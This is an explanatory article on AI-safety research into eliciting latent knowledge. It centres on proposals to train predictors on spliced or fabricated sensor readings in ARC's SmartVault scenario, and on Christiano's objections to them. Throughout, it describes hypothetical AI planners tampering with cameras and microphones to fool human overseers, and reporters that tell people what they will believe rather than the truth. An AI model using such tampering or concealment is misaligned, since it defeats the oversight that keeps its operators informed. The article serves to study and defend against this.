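# Training on fabricated sensor readings to learn what a model knows about things nobody can observe

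## What problem are fabricated sensor readings meant to solve?

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the AI safety problem of getting a model to state facts it has worked out when nobody can check the answer. Engineers can train a model to forecast what cameras and microphones will show. To forecast well, the model may have to work out facts that none of those devices shows, such as that somebody has tampered with a camera. These facts are latent knowledge because the model uses them to make its predictions but does not include them in its output.

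Training on fabricated sensor readings is one family of proposed solutions. A fabricated reading is a training target that no device recorded in the situation it is paired with. It may be a splice of two real recordings, or text that an operator typed as the output of a sensor that does not exist. The hope is that if a model learns to predict such readings, its predictions in new situations will reveal facts that its real sensors miss. The proposal dates from the end of 2021 and appears in one forum post and a handful of comments. Nobody appears to have published a test of it.

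### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the first technical report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault. It holds a diamond and many sensors and actuators that can together stop even a sophisticated burglar. People can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to operate all the actuators, so they build an AI system to do it.

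The core of that system is the predictor. It takes the camera's footage so far and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record if the vault carried out the plan. People watch predicted videos and judge how good they look, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure, the planner, then tries many action sequences and picks one whose predicted video looks good.

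A person can follow some of these plans step by step, but many others are far too complicated and can be judged only by the predicted video. A plan that keeps the diamond on its pedestal can lead to exactly the same video as one that lets a thief take it while the camera shows a picture of it. Both plans then get the same rating, so the search doesn't favor the one that protects the diamond. Tampering here means any action that makes the readings look good when what they indicate is false, including swapping the diamond for a convincing fake.

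Christiano and colleagues think adding independent sensors, perhaps cameras that watch one another, is a good idea, but they do not want to rely on it. A capable enough planner might defeat every sensor, and the owners would have to keep adding more to protect the diamond from their own security system. The researchers would rather question the predictor. If it correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond *because* a robber is going to tamper with the camera, they argue, then its internal computation must represent the tampering somewhere. If the predictor answered "no" to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", people could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

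The argument holds for a good predictor but can fail for a crude one. A model that has learned only that the picture stops changing after certain motor commands might forecast the video well enough without containing any information about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues exclude such cases by counting a training method as failed only if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. The clearest sign that the model knows its answer is wrong is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event happened.

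### Two reporters with the same score

ARC adds a component called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language. We can picture the predictor as working in two stages, first inferring what is happening and then turning that into video. The reporter branches off after the first stage.

In 2021 this was a thought experiment, but something like it now exists for language models. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models that answer questions using another model's activations, the numbers inside that model as it processes a text. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) connects this work to ELK and reports that training the answering model on activations from models that hide a secret word can give it blind spots for particular concepts instead of making it better at reading them.

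A reporter has to be trained on questions whose answers people know, so Christiano and colleagues begin with easy ones. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything it does, and any tampering with the sensors is obvious. People label these episodes confidently, and the reporter learns to match the labels. The designers hope it will keep answering truthfully when the AI's plans become too complicated for people to judge.

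Two different reporters would get a perfect score on that training set. The *direct translator* answers from the predictor's model of the world. Suppose the predictor represents what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "inside the SmartVault," "inside a robber's pack" or "out of the country." The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and gives the description that fits. The *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the footage, the actions and the predicted video would believe, and reports that without looking for the diamond.

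*ELK prize results*, a March 2022 post from the Alignment Research Center, compares these reporters in two worlds with identical videos. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a hacked camera hides a theft. If the tampering is too subtle for a person to notice, the reporters' answers to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" in the four combinations are as follows.

| Diamond | Camera | Video shows | Person's label | Human simulator | Direct translator |
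|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Honest | Diamond | Yes (right) | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen | Honest | Empty pedestal | No (right) | No | No |
| Safe | Tampered with | Diamond | Yes (right by luck) | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen | Tampered with | Diamond | Yes (wrong) | Yes | **No** |

The reporters give different answers only about the hidden theft, where the person's label is wrong. Adding hidden thefts to the training set would make matters worse, since people would label them "yes" and so reward the human simulator. Examples of clumsy tampering do not help either, because a person can see what happened and both reporters answer correctly. Asking whether the camera shows what is really happening does little better. The reporters then also give different answers about the safe diamond behind a doctored camera, but a person watching the video would get that one wrong too.

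Training reduces the reporter's total error against labels that record what a person concluded from the footage, predicted video and actions. The human simulator computes that conclusion from the same inputs, so an accurate one has zero error on any dataset that people label this way. The direct translator computes its answer from the predictor's internal state, so it has zero error only where people are right. The two reporters tie if people never make a mistake, but the human simulator has the lower error if they make even one, which is why Christiano and colleagues call it "in some sense the correct way to produce labels." It is not obvious to them which reporter training would find in the event of a tie, and that is enough to worry them.

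A very small change may separate situations people can label from ones they cannot. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a robber puts up a screen in front of the camera that plays a film of the room with the diamond in it. If the screen takes a second to go up, the camera records it moving and a person can tell that something is wrong. The robber halves the time on each new attempt, and on the tenth the screen goes up entirely between two frames. The theft is otherwise almost the same as on the ninth attempt, and the direct translator's answers hardly change. The human simulator, however, reports that the diamond is gone on the first nine attempts and that it is there on the tenth.

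### Choosing the targets

ARC asks whether anyone can build a dataset that separates "correct" from "looks correct to a human." It would need episodes that fool a person watching the video, made by someone who knows what happened by other means. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to get such episodes, starting with an operator who secretly tampers with the vault and then labels the result. They judged none sufficient in the worst case.

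ARC holds training methods to a demanding standard. It plays a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" looks for a plausible situation that defeats it. Because that situation can be unlikely, a method can lose the game and still work most of the time.

Fabricated readings are another attempt at such a dataset. They rely on the fact that supervised learning adjusts a model until its outputs match the targets paired with its inputs, without checking where those targets came from. In the SmartVault, the operators chose camera recordings as the targets, but they could use something else. They could film a room on Monday, hang a microphone in it on Tuesday, run through the same events again, and pair Tuesday's sound with Monday's video. Or they could stage a scene so that they know a fact no camera caught, and enter that fact as the reading of an imaginary device. In both cases,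 the operators' knowledge of how they made the episode replaces the missing ground truth.

This also makes the predictor itself do the reporting, instead of another model. The predictor gets a description of a sensor as an extra input and outputs what that sensor would read. A question about the diamond becomes a forecast of what a diamond detector on the pedestal would show after the plan is carried out. John Maxwell, who proposed the idea, was not sure that it solved the problem and acknowledged that he might only have moved it somewhere else.

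A *hypothetical sensor* is one that nobody has installed but somebody could build, such as a second camera behind the pedestal or a pressure plate underneath it. Operators can collect real recordings from such a device on other occasions and use them as targets. They can also install it later to check the forecasts. An *impossible sensor* is one that nobody can build, such as a device that reads a visitor's intentions. People have to write all of its readings, and nobody can install it later to check the forecasts.

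The boundary between possible and impossible sensors is less clear than the examples suggest. A jeweler can buy a diamond tester, but the vault's owners want one that no tampering could fool, which is an impossible sensor.

Hypothetical sensors that could be built may not be enough, though their readings are much easier to check than those of impossible ones. Paul Christiano gives a reason for doubt in the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*. He imagines an AI that has secretly built an army of tiny machines, which take apart the objects in a room and replace them with imitations. If somebody broke an egg, the machines would make the sound of a cracking shell and produce a yolk in time. No possible sensor would reveal the substitution, but a predictor good enough to forecast what the machines do would presumably have to represent it. The case is extreme, and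 Christiano claims only that such failures are possible. If he is right, no set of buildable sensors is guaranteed to capture every fact that matters, which is why researchers might want readings from a sensor that cannot exist.

### A small literature

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an index of posts on the subject on the discussion forum LessWrong, dates ARC's report to December 14, 2021, Maxwell's post to December 30 and Christiano's reply to December 31. Maxwell had suggested training a model to predict the readings of hypothetical sensors, and then of sensors whose technology does not exist. Christiano discussed these ideas together with proposals from several other people, and mentioned that a researcher he calls Rohin had privately suggested predicting hypothetical sensors too, along with a counterexample. Christiano's main concern was how a model would respond to the description of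 a sensor that it could tell was not there.

The constructed data, both the spliced recordings and the handwritten readings, first appears in Maxwell's reply in the comments. Christiano responded that a model trained on such data might just learn to predict whatever process had produced it. The discussion did not grow into a research program. The forum's index lists about a hundred posts up to May 2025, and Maxwell's, which drew one comment, is the only one with "sensor" in its title.

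The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its prize contest in early 2022 and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Maxwell won a prize, but for a different approach, in which a reporter earns reward when its answers are useful to a second AI. None of the six families of winning proposals uses fabricated sensor readings. This is weak evidence against the method, since ARC warned that not winning a prize was not a consistent signal of a proposal's value.

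The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since turned to other methods. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a staff member, speaking for himself, describes an agenda centered on using a model's structure to estimate how often it would fail catastrophically. He still regards the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good as "a real technical problem." Theorists elsewhere have kept working on the original question. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examines the difficulty of designing an AI system that reports honestly on variables hidden from the person asking.

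No experiment seems to have trained a predictor on fabricated sensor readings and then examined what it had learned. Researchers have mostly studied language models that withhold something. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) surveys related work that includes models with implanted secrets, "quirky" models whose behavior depends on a cue in the prompt, censored models, and models that underperform on purpose. The closest work is *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), which provides datasets for testing whether techniques can recover the truth from a model that has learned to predict several measurements, some of them unreliable.

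Engineers already use invented sensor data. In *AgentSense* (2025), language-model agents act out daily life in simulated homes and set off virtual sensors. A model that recognizes household activities trains first on the virtual readings and then on real ones, and its accuracy on data from real homes shows whether the virtual readings helped. Developers could run the same kind of check on a hypothetical sensor by building it, but they would have no real readings to compare with if the sensor were impossible.

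## Can a model predict a sensor that was never installed?

A predictor trained on one fixed camera learns to predict only that camera's output. Maxwell's first construction makes the sensor one of the inputs, so operators can later get predictions for sensors they never installed.

### Placing sensors at random

X is the predictor's usual input, and Y is the camera's readings. Maxwell adds six numbers to X. Latitude, longitude and height give the camera's position, and yaw, pitch and roll give its orientation. To make a training example, the operators draw six random numbers, mount a real camera at that position and orientation, run an episode and record the footage.

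Each episode supplies footage from only one camera position, but over many episodes the camera will have been almost everywhere. The easiest way for a model to do well at every position may be to work out where things are in the room and then draw the view from the requested spot. If the model does this, the operators can enter the coordinates of a bare patch of wall and get a prediction of what a camera there would show. Maxwell saw this mainly as a building block for later ideas. The intuition behind it was that tampering gets harder with more sensors to fool.

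The random draw matters because if the operators aimed the camera at the back door only on nights when they expected a burglar, the model would learn to predict a burglar whenever somebody asked about the back door. Drug trials deal with the same problem by assigning treatment at random. Nobody can observe one patient both with and without the drug, but random assignment lets researchers estimate what the drug would have done for the patients who didn't get it.

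We can write the comparison as an equation. Let Y<sub>p</sub> be the reading that a camera at position p would give in some episode. The data contain Y<sub>p</sub> only for episodes in which the camera really was at p, so a model trained to minimize squared error learns the average over those episodes. The operators want the average over all episodes with the same input X, and they get it if

E[Y<sub>p</sub> | X, camera at p] = E[Y<sub>p</sub> | X].

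This holds if the operators choose the position at random and X contains no information about their choice. It can fail if X reveals where the camera is, for instance because a second camera has filmed it. Even when the equation holds, Y<sub>p</sub> is the reading a camera would have given if somebody had installed it, including whatever a thief would have done on noticing the camera.

### From coordinates to descriptions

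Maxwell next adds a seventh input for the type of sensor (visual, auditory or touch), which the operators also draw at random. But the type is only a label, so a model trained on three types has no basis for predicting a fourth.

So Maxwell replaces the label with a written description of what the sensor measures and what its output looks like. A model that already understands English could then relate a new sensor to ones it was trained on. For example, a microphone that picks up only low notes is easy to describe in terms of an ordinary microphone. He thought the method would work best with a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, such as GPT, already trained on a great deal of text.

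The operators could give such a model practice by building odd devices. Maxwell suggests, for example, building a camera that produces upside-down pictures and describing it to the model as a modified camera. He also credits Romeo Stevens with the idea of removing all knowledge of some real type of sensor from the model, then asking it to predict that sensor's readings from a description. Both exercises use real recordings as targets.

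Christiano doubted that the second one would work with an intelligent model. It is hard to know much about human civilization without knowing that people can build microphones, and removing that knowledge might damage the model's performance elsewhere. He also doubted that the practice would carry over to stranger devices, such as an invisible camera that nobody can touch, which, unlike a microphone, doesn't fit with everything else the model knows about physics.

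### Searching for a sensor that changes the verdict

A person cannot look at predicted readings from every possible sensor. Maxwell proposes training a second model to predict what a person would conclude from a given set of readings, then searching for a sensor whose predicted readings would change that conclusion. He calls this a "pivotal" sensor.

Suppose the vault's own camera, S1, is predicted to show the diamond in place, and the second model forecasts the verdict "diamond protected." The search then tries adding other sensors. If adding some sensor S3 changes the forecast verdict to "diamond stolen," then S3 is pivotal, and the operators should look into the episode. The search could use a generative model to suggest candidate sensors or try them all. It could also look for combinations. For example, two touch sensors, one that the robber crosses on the way in and one on the way out,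 might show that he has gained exactly the weight of the diamond.

The second model is a human simulator, but that does less harm here than in ARC's original problem because the search can supply the evidence the person lacked. The method depends instead on whether the predictor gives an accurate reading for S3.

Maxwell extended the idea from sensors to the person watching. The second model could also take as inputs how long a person has to examine the readings and how many hours of instruction they have had in how the vault works. If the predicted verdict changes when either number goes up, the footage may contain something that a hurried or untrained viewer would miss.

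He also worried that a search for readings that would change a person's judgment might turn up an "infohazard," information that does harm by being known, instead of evidence about the diamond. He suggested searching only among basic sensors, such as cameras, microphones and touch sensors, and leaving out exotic ones whose output could contain agents.

Ordinary errors could also cause false alarms. If each hypothetical sensor had a 1 percent chance of a wrong reading that changed "protected" to "stolen," and the errors were independent, a search through 100 sensors would raise a false alarm in about 63 percent of safe episodes. A search through 1,000 would do so in nearly all of them. Real errors would not be independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but a longer search gives the predictor more chances to be wrong. The operators would need some way to check an alarm, such as installing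 the sensor in question.

Christiano thought pivotal sensors were very similar to proposals by two other contributors, in which an AI designs experiments to expose tampering, and he answered them together. In the Alignment Research Center's post on counterexamples, he worries that an experiment can itself involve tampering. If an AI can produce alarming evidence in any vault, including one where no tampering has occurred, the evidence is useless for detecting tampering.

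Exposing old tampering could take more steps than faking new evidence. Christiano imagines an AI that spends 10N + 100 steps on tampering that takes N steps to undo. Tampering that took 200 steps can be revealed in 10, but tampering that took 1,100 steps takes 100 to reveal, which is as many as the shortest new tampering would take under the same formula. If the AI tampers for even longer, the doctored vault could look safer than an untouched one.

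A predicted reading from a passive camera avoids this problem because nobody has to do anything in the vault to get it, but the prediction is about a camera that does not exist.

### What video models do with places they have not seen

Machine learning has made progress on the easiest part of Maxwell's scheme, drawing a scene from a chosen camera position. A video world model generates footage of an environment while a user steers a virtual camera through it. *WorldCrafter* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents one that starts from a single image or a written prompt. When the user requests a viewpoint, a memory component gathers what earlier views showed and compresses it into a fixed amount of data, suited to that viewpoint, for the video generator to use. Yu, Liu and colleagues report substantial gains in camera control and in consistency during explorations of around a minute.

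The requested viewpoint plays much the same role as Maxwell's six numbers. But a photograph of a room leaves much of it out of frame, and the model has to make up the rest. With a written prompt, there is no actual room for the footage to match. Consistency only requires a second look to agree with the first. A model could invent a diamond behind a pillar, show it in the same place on every visit and still score well, but the SmartVault's owners need to know what is actually behind their pillar.

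Even consistency has been hard to achieve. *AnchorWeave* (2026) describes existing camera-controllable video models as "typically memoryless." They work from the current camera settings or a short stretch of recent video, and have no reliable way to keep a room's layout stable through long, complicated camera movements. *AnchorWeave* addresses this by storing the geometry of small areas and retrieving several of them for each new view.

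*LiveWorld* (2026) addresses a weakness closer to the vault problem. Some systems keep an explicit three-dimensional record of a scene, such as a point cloud, a set of points marking where surfaces are. The record preserves the scene as it was when it was observed and misses anything that changes out of sight. If such a system recorded the diamond at noon, it would presumably still draw the diamond at one o'clock, even if a thief had taken it in between. *LiveWorld* proposes a framework that keeps updating the unseen parts of the scene.

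A SmartVault predictor would have to do that and also get the changes right, perhaps from only a faint noise or a slight shift in a shadow. These three systems were built for a different goal, which was to generate scenes that people can explore. Their results make it plausible that a model can take a camera position as an input, but they provide little evidence that its picture of an unseen place would reflect facts it has worked out rather than what such places usually look like.

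### Asking about a camera that is not there

Christiano's main objection starts from the fact that every reading in Maxwell's dataset comes from a sensor that someone actually installed. If the predictor can tell which sensors exist, either from the footage or by inferring their positions from the operators' past actions, then the description it receives will match what it has inferred throughout training.

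Now an operator types in a description of a camera behind the pedestal, but everything else in the input indicates that the camera doesn't exist. No training example covers this conflict. The model has learned to predict what the dataset contains, given its other observations and the typed description. A predictor with a good model of the world might infer that "something funny is going on" with the dataset, since a camera that doesn't exist cannot have recorded anything. Christiano finds it quite plausible that this would be the most natural behavior for such a predictor. To give the answer the operators wanted, it would have to reason about a physically impossible situation, which training never required.

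The model could also go wrong by taking the description at face value. If it accepts that the camera exists despite strong evidence that it does not, it may infer an explanation for how the camera got there, for example that an intruder hid it, and then predict footage of a room with an intruder inside.

In the equation above, X now reveals where the cameras are, so the average over episodes with a camera at p no longer applies to an episode without one. Christiano argues that if the operators can trust predictions only for sensors they have installed, they are back to installing many sensors and hoping the AI can't tamper with them all.

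He also raises a problem with what the question means. An AI might search for sensors and tamper with every one it finds. If the camera behind the pedestal had existed, the AI would have found and tampered with it too. The correct prediction of what it "would have shown" might then be a doctored picture of the diamond.

Maxwell agreed that predictions for absent sensors could fail, but he expected the failures to be easy to notice. The system might respond with static, for instance, whereas a human simulator gives answers that look sensible. Operators would notice static, but a model whose training targets are all clean footage may produce clean footage even when it has no relevant information, as video world models do when they fill in places they have never seen. Operators might not realize that a convincing picture of an empty corner was invented.

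He also pointed out that the operators control the data and can leave out records of their own past actions. A model trained by ordinary supervised learning does not necessarily need information about whether the sensor it is predicting exists. That may change if a real camera turns toward the spot where the imaginary one should be and films a bare wall. For this case, Maxwell proposed adding examples in which a sensor is absent but the target is still a normal reading. The operators would have to splice these examples together from separate recordings.

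### The pinhole question

Maxwell's other reply was that operators can reword a question about what a camera at some spot would record so that it doesn't imply any camera exists. They can ask what file would result if the light passing through a pinhole at one set of coordinates fell on a plane at another, and somebody digitized the image in the format of a particular brand of camera. People answer hypothetical questions like this without much trouble, and Maxwell saw no reason why a model would have to treat them as claims about the world.

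Comparing three situations at the described spot shows that the new wording changes the question. Assume that a thief is in the room and is clearly visible from that spot.

| At the described spot | Light reaching the spot | What a camera there would record | Recording available for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working camera | Thief | Thief | Thief |
| A camera with a doctored feed | Thief | Empty room | Empty room |
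| No camera | Thief | Thief, or an empty room if the thief would have doctored it | None |

The pinhole question asks for the second column. This avoids Christiano's problem about what the sensor "would have shown," because there is no imaginary device to tamper with.

If a model starts with no knowledge of English, there is no reason to expect the wording to change what it *learns*. Suppose the operators replace "a camera at p" with the pinhole phrase in every training example and keep the same recordings as targets. Any rule that fitted the old dataset has a counterpart that fits the new one equally well, and for this model the two phrases are just different strings attached to the same data.

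Maxwell hoped that a pretrained model's existing associations with words like "light" and "pinhole" would help. If training favors rules built from concepts the model already has, these words might push it toward geometry and away from guesses about who typed what into the dataset. He noted that this could also be a disadvantage, since a model that performs thought experiments the way people do might repeat their mistakes.

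If someone has doctored a camera's feed, the recording shows an empty room, but the right answer to the pinhole question is the thief. If the operators use that recording as the target, they penalize the model for answering correctly. If they leave it out, the model gets no training on tampering, which is the case they care about most. They could avoid both problems by substituting footage from a camera nobody had tampered with, but then they are fabricating the target, so the rewording is not enough by itself.

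Nobody seems to have tried a fairly simple experiment on the wording. Researchers could train two copies of the same pretrained model on the same recordings, one with the camera wording and one with the pinhole wording, and then ask both about places where the input plainly shows there is no camera. In a simulated room, they could render the true view from each place and see which copy's predictions were closer.

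### Building the sensor inside the prediction

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* announced the contest, along with prizes for four people who had already made proposals. Maxwell received $2,000, and later won a separate prize for his other approach. ARC expanded the contest rules to include its counterexamples, so new entries had to address them.

In the comments, another of the four winners tried to rebut Christiano's objection. This commenter conceded that describing a magical sensor to the predictor would probably lead to strange behavior, and proposed having a separate AI write step-by-step instructions for building a real one. The situation the predictor forecasts would include people carrying out those instructions, so the sensor would exist in that future because somebody built it. People could test the design beforehand in many different conditions to make sure the sensor measured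 what it was supposed to.

This answers the objection about absent sensors better than the pinhole question does, because the description no longer conflicts with the rest of the input. But it requires a real sensor again, which the AI might find and tamper with. It also changes the plan being examined, which can matter a great deal. In an extreme example that Christiano devised for a different proposal, an AI first installs a device that cuts the power to its own motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a fingerprint computed in advance. Any change to those actions stops the AI before it can tamper with anything. If the vault's own machinery had to build the new sensor, the predictor might correctly forecast that the diamond would be safe under the altered plan, and the operators would learn nothing about the original.

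The commenter also argued that the range of possible sensors is large but finite. Sensors differ in the kind of signal they detect, its wavelength and strength, and how densely the detectors are packed and how they are oriented. An AI could help people cover this range. Some sensors could disturb the scene and record the result, for example by sending an innocent bystander into the diamond room and filming what happens. Another AI, the "terrifier," would look for the set of readings most likely to make people reject a plan. It would have to explain them in fewer than five pages so that a committee could check that it was not frightening people for no reason. This check guards against Maxwell's "bad reasons" more directly than allowing only basic sensors, but it depends on the committee recognizing misleading explanations.

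In every case the commenter could think of, a small enough sensor would detect Christiano's army of tiny machines at some point before all of them were active. The predictor presumably has to represent those earlier moments to forecast the later ones, so the search could include them. Christiano's example leaves room for this reply because he mostly describes the machines once they can imitate the objects in the room. But in its contest rules, ARC asked for methods that work even when nobody, including people with AI assistants, sees anything suspicious at any stage of the plan.

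A later commenter accepted the sensor-building idea for facts that an instrument could verify and people could understand, but thought it too optimistic to assume that these facts include everything important. The commenter's counterexamples were justice, consciousness, and harms that take a very long time to appear.

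## How can spliced recordings stand in for a missing or broken sensor?

A model trained only on readings from installed sensors is not trained to predict what an absent sensor would record. Maxwell proposed creating training examples for this by taking the input from one recording and the target from another, and he outlined two ways to do it in a forum comment. In one, the microphone is not in the room when the camera films it, and in the other, a robot arm has broken the microphone.

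### The missing microphone

The operators put a camera in the middle of the vault, which has no microphone. The camera turns noisily through a full circle and films the walls. The operators then mount a microphone on an inside wall and repeat the sweep with both devices on. The training example joins the film from the first sweep to the sound from the second, so the model has to predict what the microphone recorded from film of the room without a microphone.

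The noise gives the microphone something to pick up, and the full turn means the film includes the bare patch of wall where the microphone will hang. A rule that forecasts silence or static for a missing device does badly on this example. Maxwell expected training to favor a rule that forecasts what a working microphone at that spot would record, because that rule does well whether or not one is there.

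The splice supplies a target that placing sensors at random could not, but it only works if the two sweeps match. Random differences, such as a truck passing during one sweep, add noise to the target without biasing the model, but consistent differences do bias it. If the technician who hangs the microphone always leaves a rattling ladder behind, the model will learn to predict a rattle in rooms that have no ladder. The operators could guard against this by reversing the order half the time, recording the sound first and then taking the microphone down to shoot the film.

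The need for a match also limits what the episodes can contain, because a burglar won't repeat his movements as closely as a motor does. The operators would have to use scripted events or work in a simulated vault, where they could run the same events twice and change only the microphone. The episodes would also need to vary. If every episode contained the same sweep, a model could score well by memorizing one hum, without using the film. If a tool dropped in some episodes and a door slammed in others, the model would have to infer the sound from the film.

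### The broken microphone

Maxwell's other recipe starts with a working microphone in a corner of the vault and has five stages.

| Stage | What happens in the vault | What the model gets | What it has to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The microphone records normally | Film | The microphone's recording |
| Approach | A robot arm moves right next to it | Film and arm movements | The microphone's recording |
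| Tampering | The arm damages it so that it no longer picks up footsteps | Film and arm movements | The signal "TAMPERING ACTIVE" |
| Replacement | The operators throw it away and install a new one with the same specifications | Nothing | Nothing |
| Walk | Somebody walks beneath the new microphone in full view of the camera | Film | The new microphone's recording, including the footsteps |

The operators cut the act of replacing the microphone out of both the film and the sound. In the finished episode, the arm breaks a microphone, somebody walks past, and the recording contains footsteps anyway. If the model uses a rule that keeps track of the broken device, it predicts no footsteps and is penalized. A rule that predicts what a working microphone in that corner would pick up gets the footsteps right.

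A real device recorded the footsteps, so that part of the target is accurate even in details the operators never noticed. But the operators typed the signal, which is only as good as their judgment of when tampering begins and ends. The approach stage is useful because the arm is close to the microphone but hasn't yet done any harm, so a model that raises the alarm whenever an arm is nearby will be wrong during that stage.

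If a model learned both parts, its forecast for a complicated plan could contain both an alarm and the sound of what happened next. The operators could reject the plan based on either.

The cut causes a problem if the damage is visible. Suppose the arm tears off a cable, and after the cut the film shows the cable in place. The model might reasonably infer that somebody repaired the microphone and forecast footsteps for that reason. It would then forecast silence in real use, when nobody makes the repair. The operators could avoid this by keeping the microphone out of the camera's view or by damaging it without leaving a visible mark.

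### A twin that survives the attack

Maxwell thought the operators might be able to do without the typed signal. They would use two microphones that are identical except that a particular way of tampering works on only one of them. The arm would make exactly the same movements with each, and the operators would splice the recordings. Maxwell did not say exactly how, but the most natural way is to take the film and arm movements from the run with the vulnerable microphone and the sound from the other run.

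For example, the arm might cut a power cable, and the twin might have a hidden battery. The twin would record the blade, the cable hitting the floor and then the footsteps. This target has no gap and no typed text, and the film has no cut that could suggest a repair. A model that predicts silence after the cable is cut still gets a high loss.

The operators lose the explicit alarm, although the sound of someone cutting a cable is still informative. They also need engineers who know how to defeat the attack. A battery protects a microphone from a severed cable but not from a hammer, so different kinds of tampering may need different twins.

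### How many episodes would it take?

A simplified calculation shows how spliced episodes could overcome a model's initial preference for the wrong rule. Suppose only two rules are possible after the arm has damaged the device. "Predict the damaged device" gives footsteps a probability of 0.01, and "predict an intact device" gives them 0.99. The target contains footsteps in every spliced episode.

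A standard way to score a forecast is to take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the target contains. The unit is the nat, and a lead of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In each episode, the damaged-device rule has a loss of −ln 0.01, or about 4.61, and the intact-device rule has a loss of −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. The difference is

ln(0.99 / 0.01) = ln 99 ≈ 4.6 nats.

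Now suppose that the intact-device rule starts out 20 nats less likely, which means odds of about 485 million to one against it. After n episodes, its lead in nats is

4.6n − 20.

The odds are still about five to one against it after four episodes, but about 20 to one in its favor after five. If the rules were less certain, giving footsteps probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, each episode would add only ln 9, about 2.2 nats, and it would take ten episodes for the odds to favor it.

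The calculation assumes that the episodes are independent. Five copies of the same recording would change the training loss as much as five separate recordings, but would provide only as much evidence as one. Episodes that share a microphone, a corridor and a walker provide more evidence than copies but less than independent recordings.

It also assumes that there are no other rules, which leaves out the fabrication hypothesis, "predict what the maker of this dataset inserted," even though that rule would predict the footsteps just as well. The starting figure of 20 nats is invented. Training a neural network does not begin with a list of rules and their odds, so the figure stands in for how strongly training favors one rule over the other. Nobody knows how large that preference would be in a real predictor.

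Ordinary recordings of tampering, unlike spliced ones, favor the damaged-device rule. If the arm breaks a microphone and nobody replaces it, the real recording has no footsteps, and the rule gains 4.6 nats. With 100 such recordings in the dataset, the operators would need 105 spliced episodes to get the same result as before. They can't delete the ordinary recordings, because they also want the predictor to forecast what the vault's real devices will record, including when somebody has tampered with them.

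A better solution is to use a different description for each job. The operators could pair ordinary recordings with "the microphone in the corner, in whatever condition it is in" and spliced ones with "an undamaged microphone in the corner." The damaged-device rule would then be right for the first description and the intact-device rule for the second, so the two sets of examples would no longer conflict. If the two descriptions led to different forecasts for a plan, that would be a sign of tampering.

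### Training on simulated faults

Engineers who monitor machinery already train models in a similar way, but to handle sensor faults rather than theft. In *One Masked Model is All You Need*, Fu and Yan (2024) corrupt the readings of one or more randomly chosen sensors, up to a fifth of the total, often by replacing them with random values from the sensor's normal range. The model has to reconstruct the original readings from the other sensors. As in Maxwell's recipe, the input includes a broken sensor's readings and the target comes from an intact sensor. But Fu and Yan simulate the fault by altering numbers in a file, so they already have the true readings.

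Once the model is trained, the system hides each sensor's reading in turn, and the model predicts it from the others. If the real reading is too far from the prediction, the system treats the sensor as faulty and uses the prediction instead.

Fu and Yan tested this on GE offshore wind turbines, where twelve proximity sensors help estimate the forces bending the blades. When they added a constant error to sensor readings, the mean squared error of the force estimates rose by 349 to 1,099 percent, depending on the blade and the direction of bending. With the model's corrections, it rose by only 6 to 20 percent.

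Small faults were harder to detect. On data from an industrial test facility, Fu and Yan scored the method by how well it separated faulty readings from normal ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.90 for a one-degree error in a temperature sensor but only 0.63 for a 0.2 bar error in a pressure sensor.

These results show that a model can learn to predict what an intact sensor would read when the real one is wrong, at least for simple faults and when the other sensors are right. Fu and Yan assume that most faults affect a single sensor, and they recommend raising an alarm instead of attempting a correction when many fail at once. A planner that tampers with every sensor would cause many to fail at once. The SmartVault's predictor has an advantage over the turbine model because it also receives the planned actions. If it can infer what those actions do, it may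 not need an untampered sensor.

### Would the missing sensor have been tampered with too?

Splicing is also relevant to an objection Christiano raises in the Alignment Research Center's post on counterexamples. He argues that an AI that tampers with every sensor it finds would have tampered with the hypothetical sensor too. He considers this case more realistic than his example of an army of tiny machines.

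As with the pinhole wording, the operators could be asking either what an installed microphone would record after anything the AI did to it, or what a working one would record of the sound that actually reaches the spot.

We can write the difference down. Let L<sub>0</sub> be the sound at the spot with no microphone there, and L<sub>1</sub> the sound if there were one. Let g(L, c) be the recording that a device in condition c makes of the sound L. The two questions ask for

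g(L<sub>1</sub>, the condition the AI would leave it in) and g(L<sub>0</sub>, intact).

The operators want the second. The missing-microphone recipe gives them g(L<sub>1</sub>, intact), which is close to it because they repeat the same events, keeping L<sub>1</sub> close to L<sub>0</sub>. But nobody tampers with anything in that recipe, so the two questions have nearly the same answer and the model can't learn from the data which one the operators mean.

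In the broken-microphone recipe, the arm really does tamper with the microphone, but the training target still contains what an intact microphone recorded. A model that predicts the tampered reading therefore has a higher loss. The operators define the question through these examples, so they don't have to accept the tampered reading as correct just because the English wording of the question allows it.

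They could also stage Christiano's case more directly. They would program the arm to cut the cable of any microphone it finds, show the model that program, and film the arm searching an empty vault. Then they would hang a microphone in the vault, switch off the cutting routine, and record the sound as the arm repeats the same movements. Training on the film spliced with this sound would penalize a model that reasons, "The arm would have found the microphone and cut its cable, so the recording is silent."

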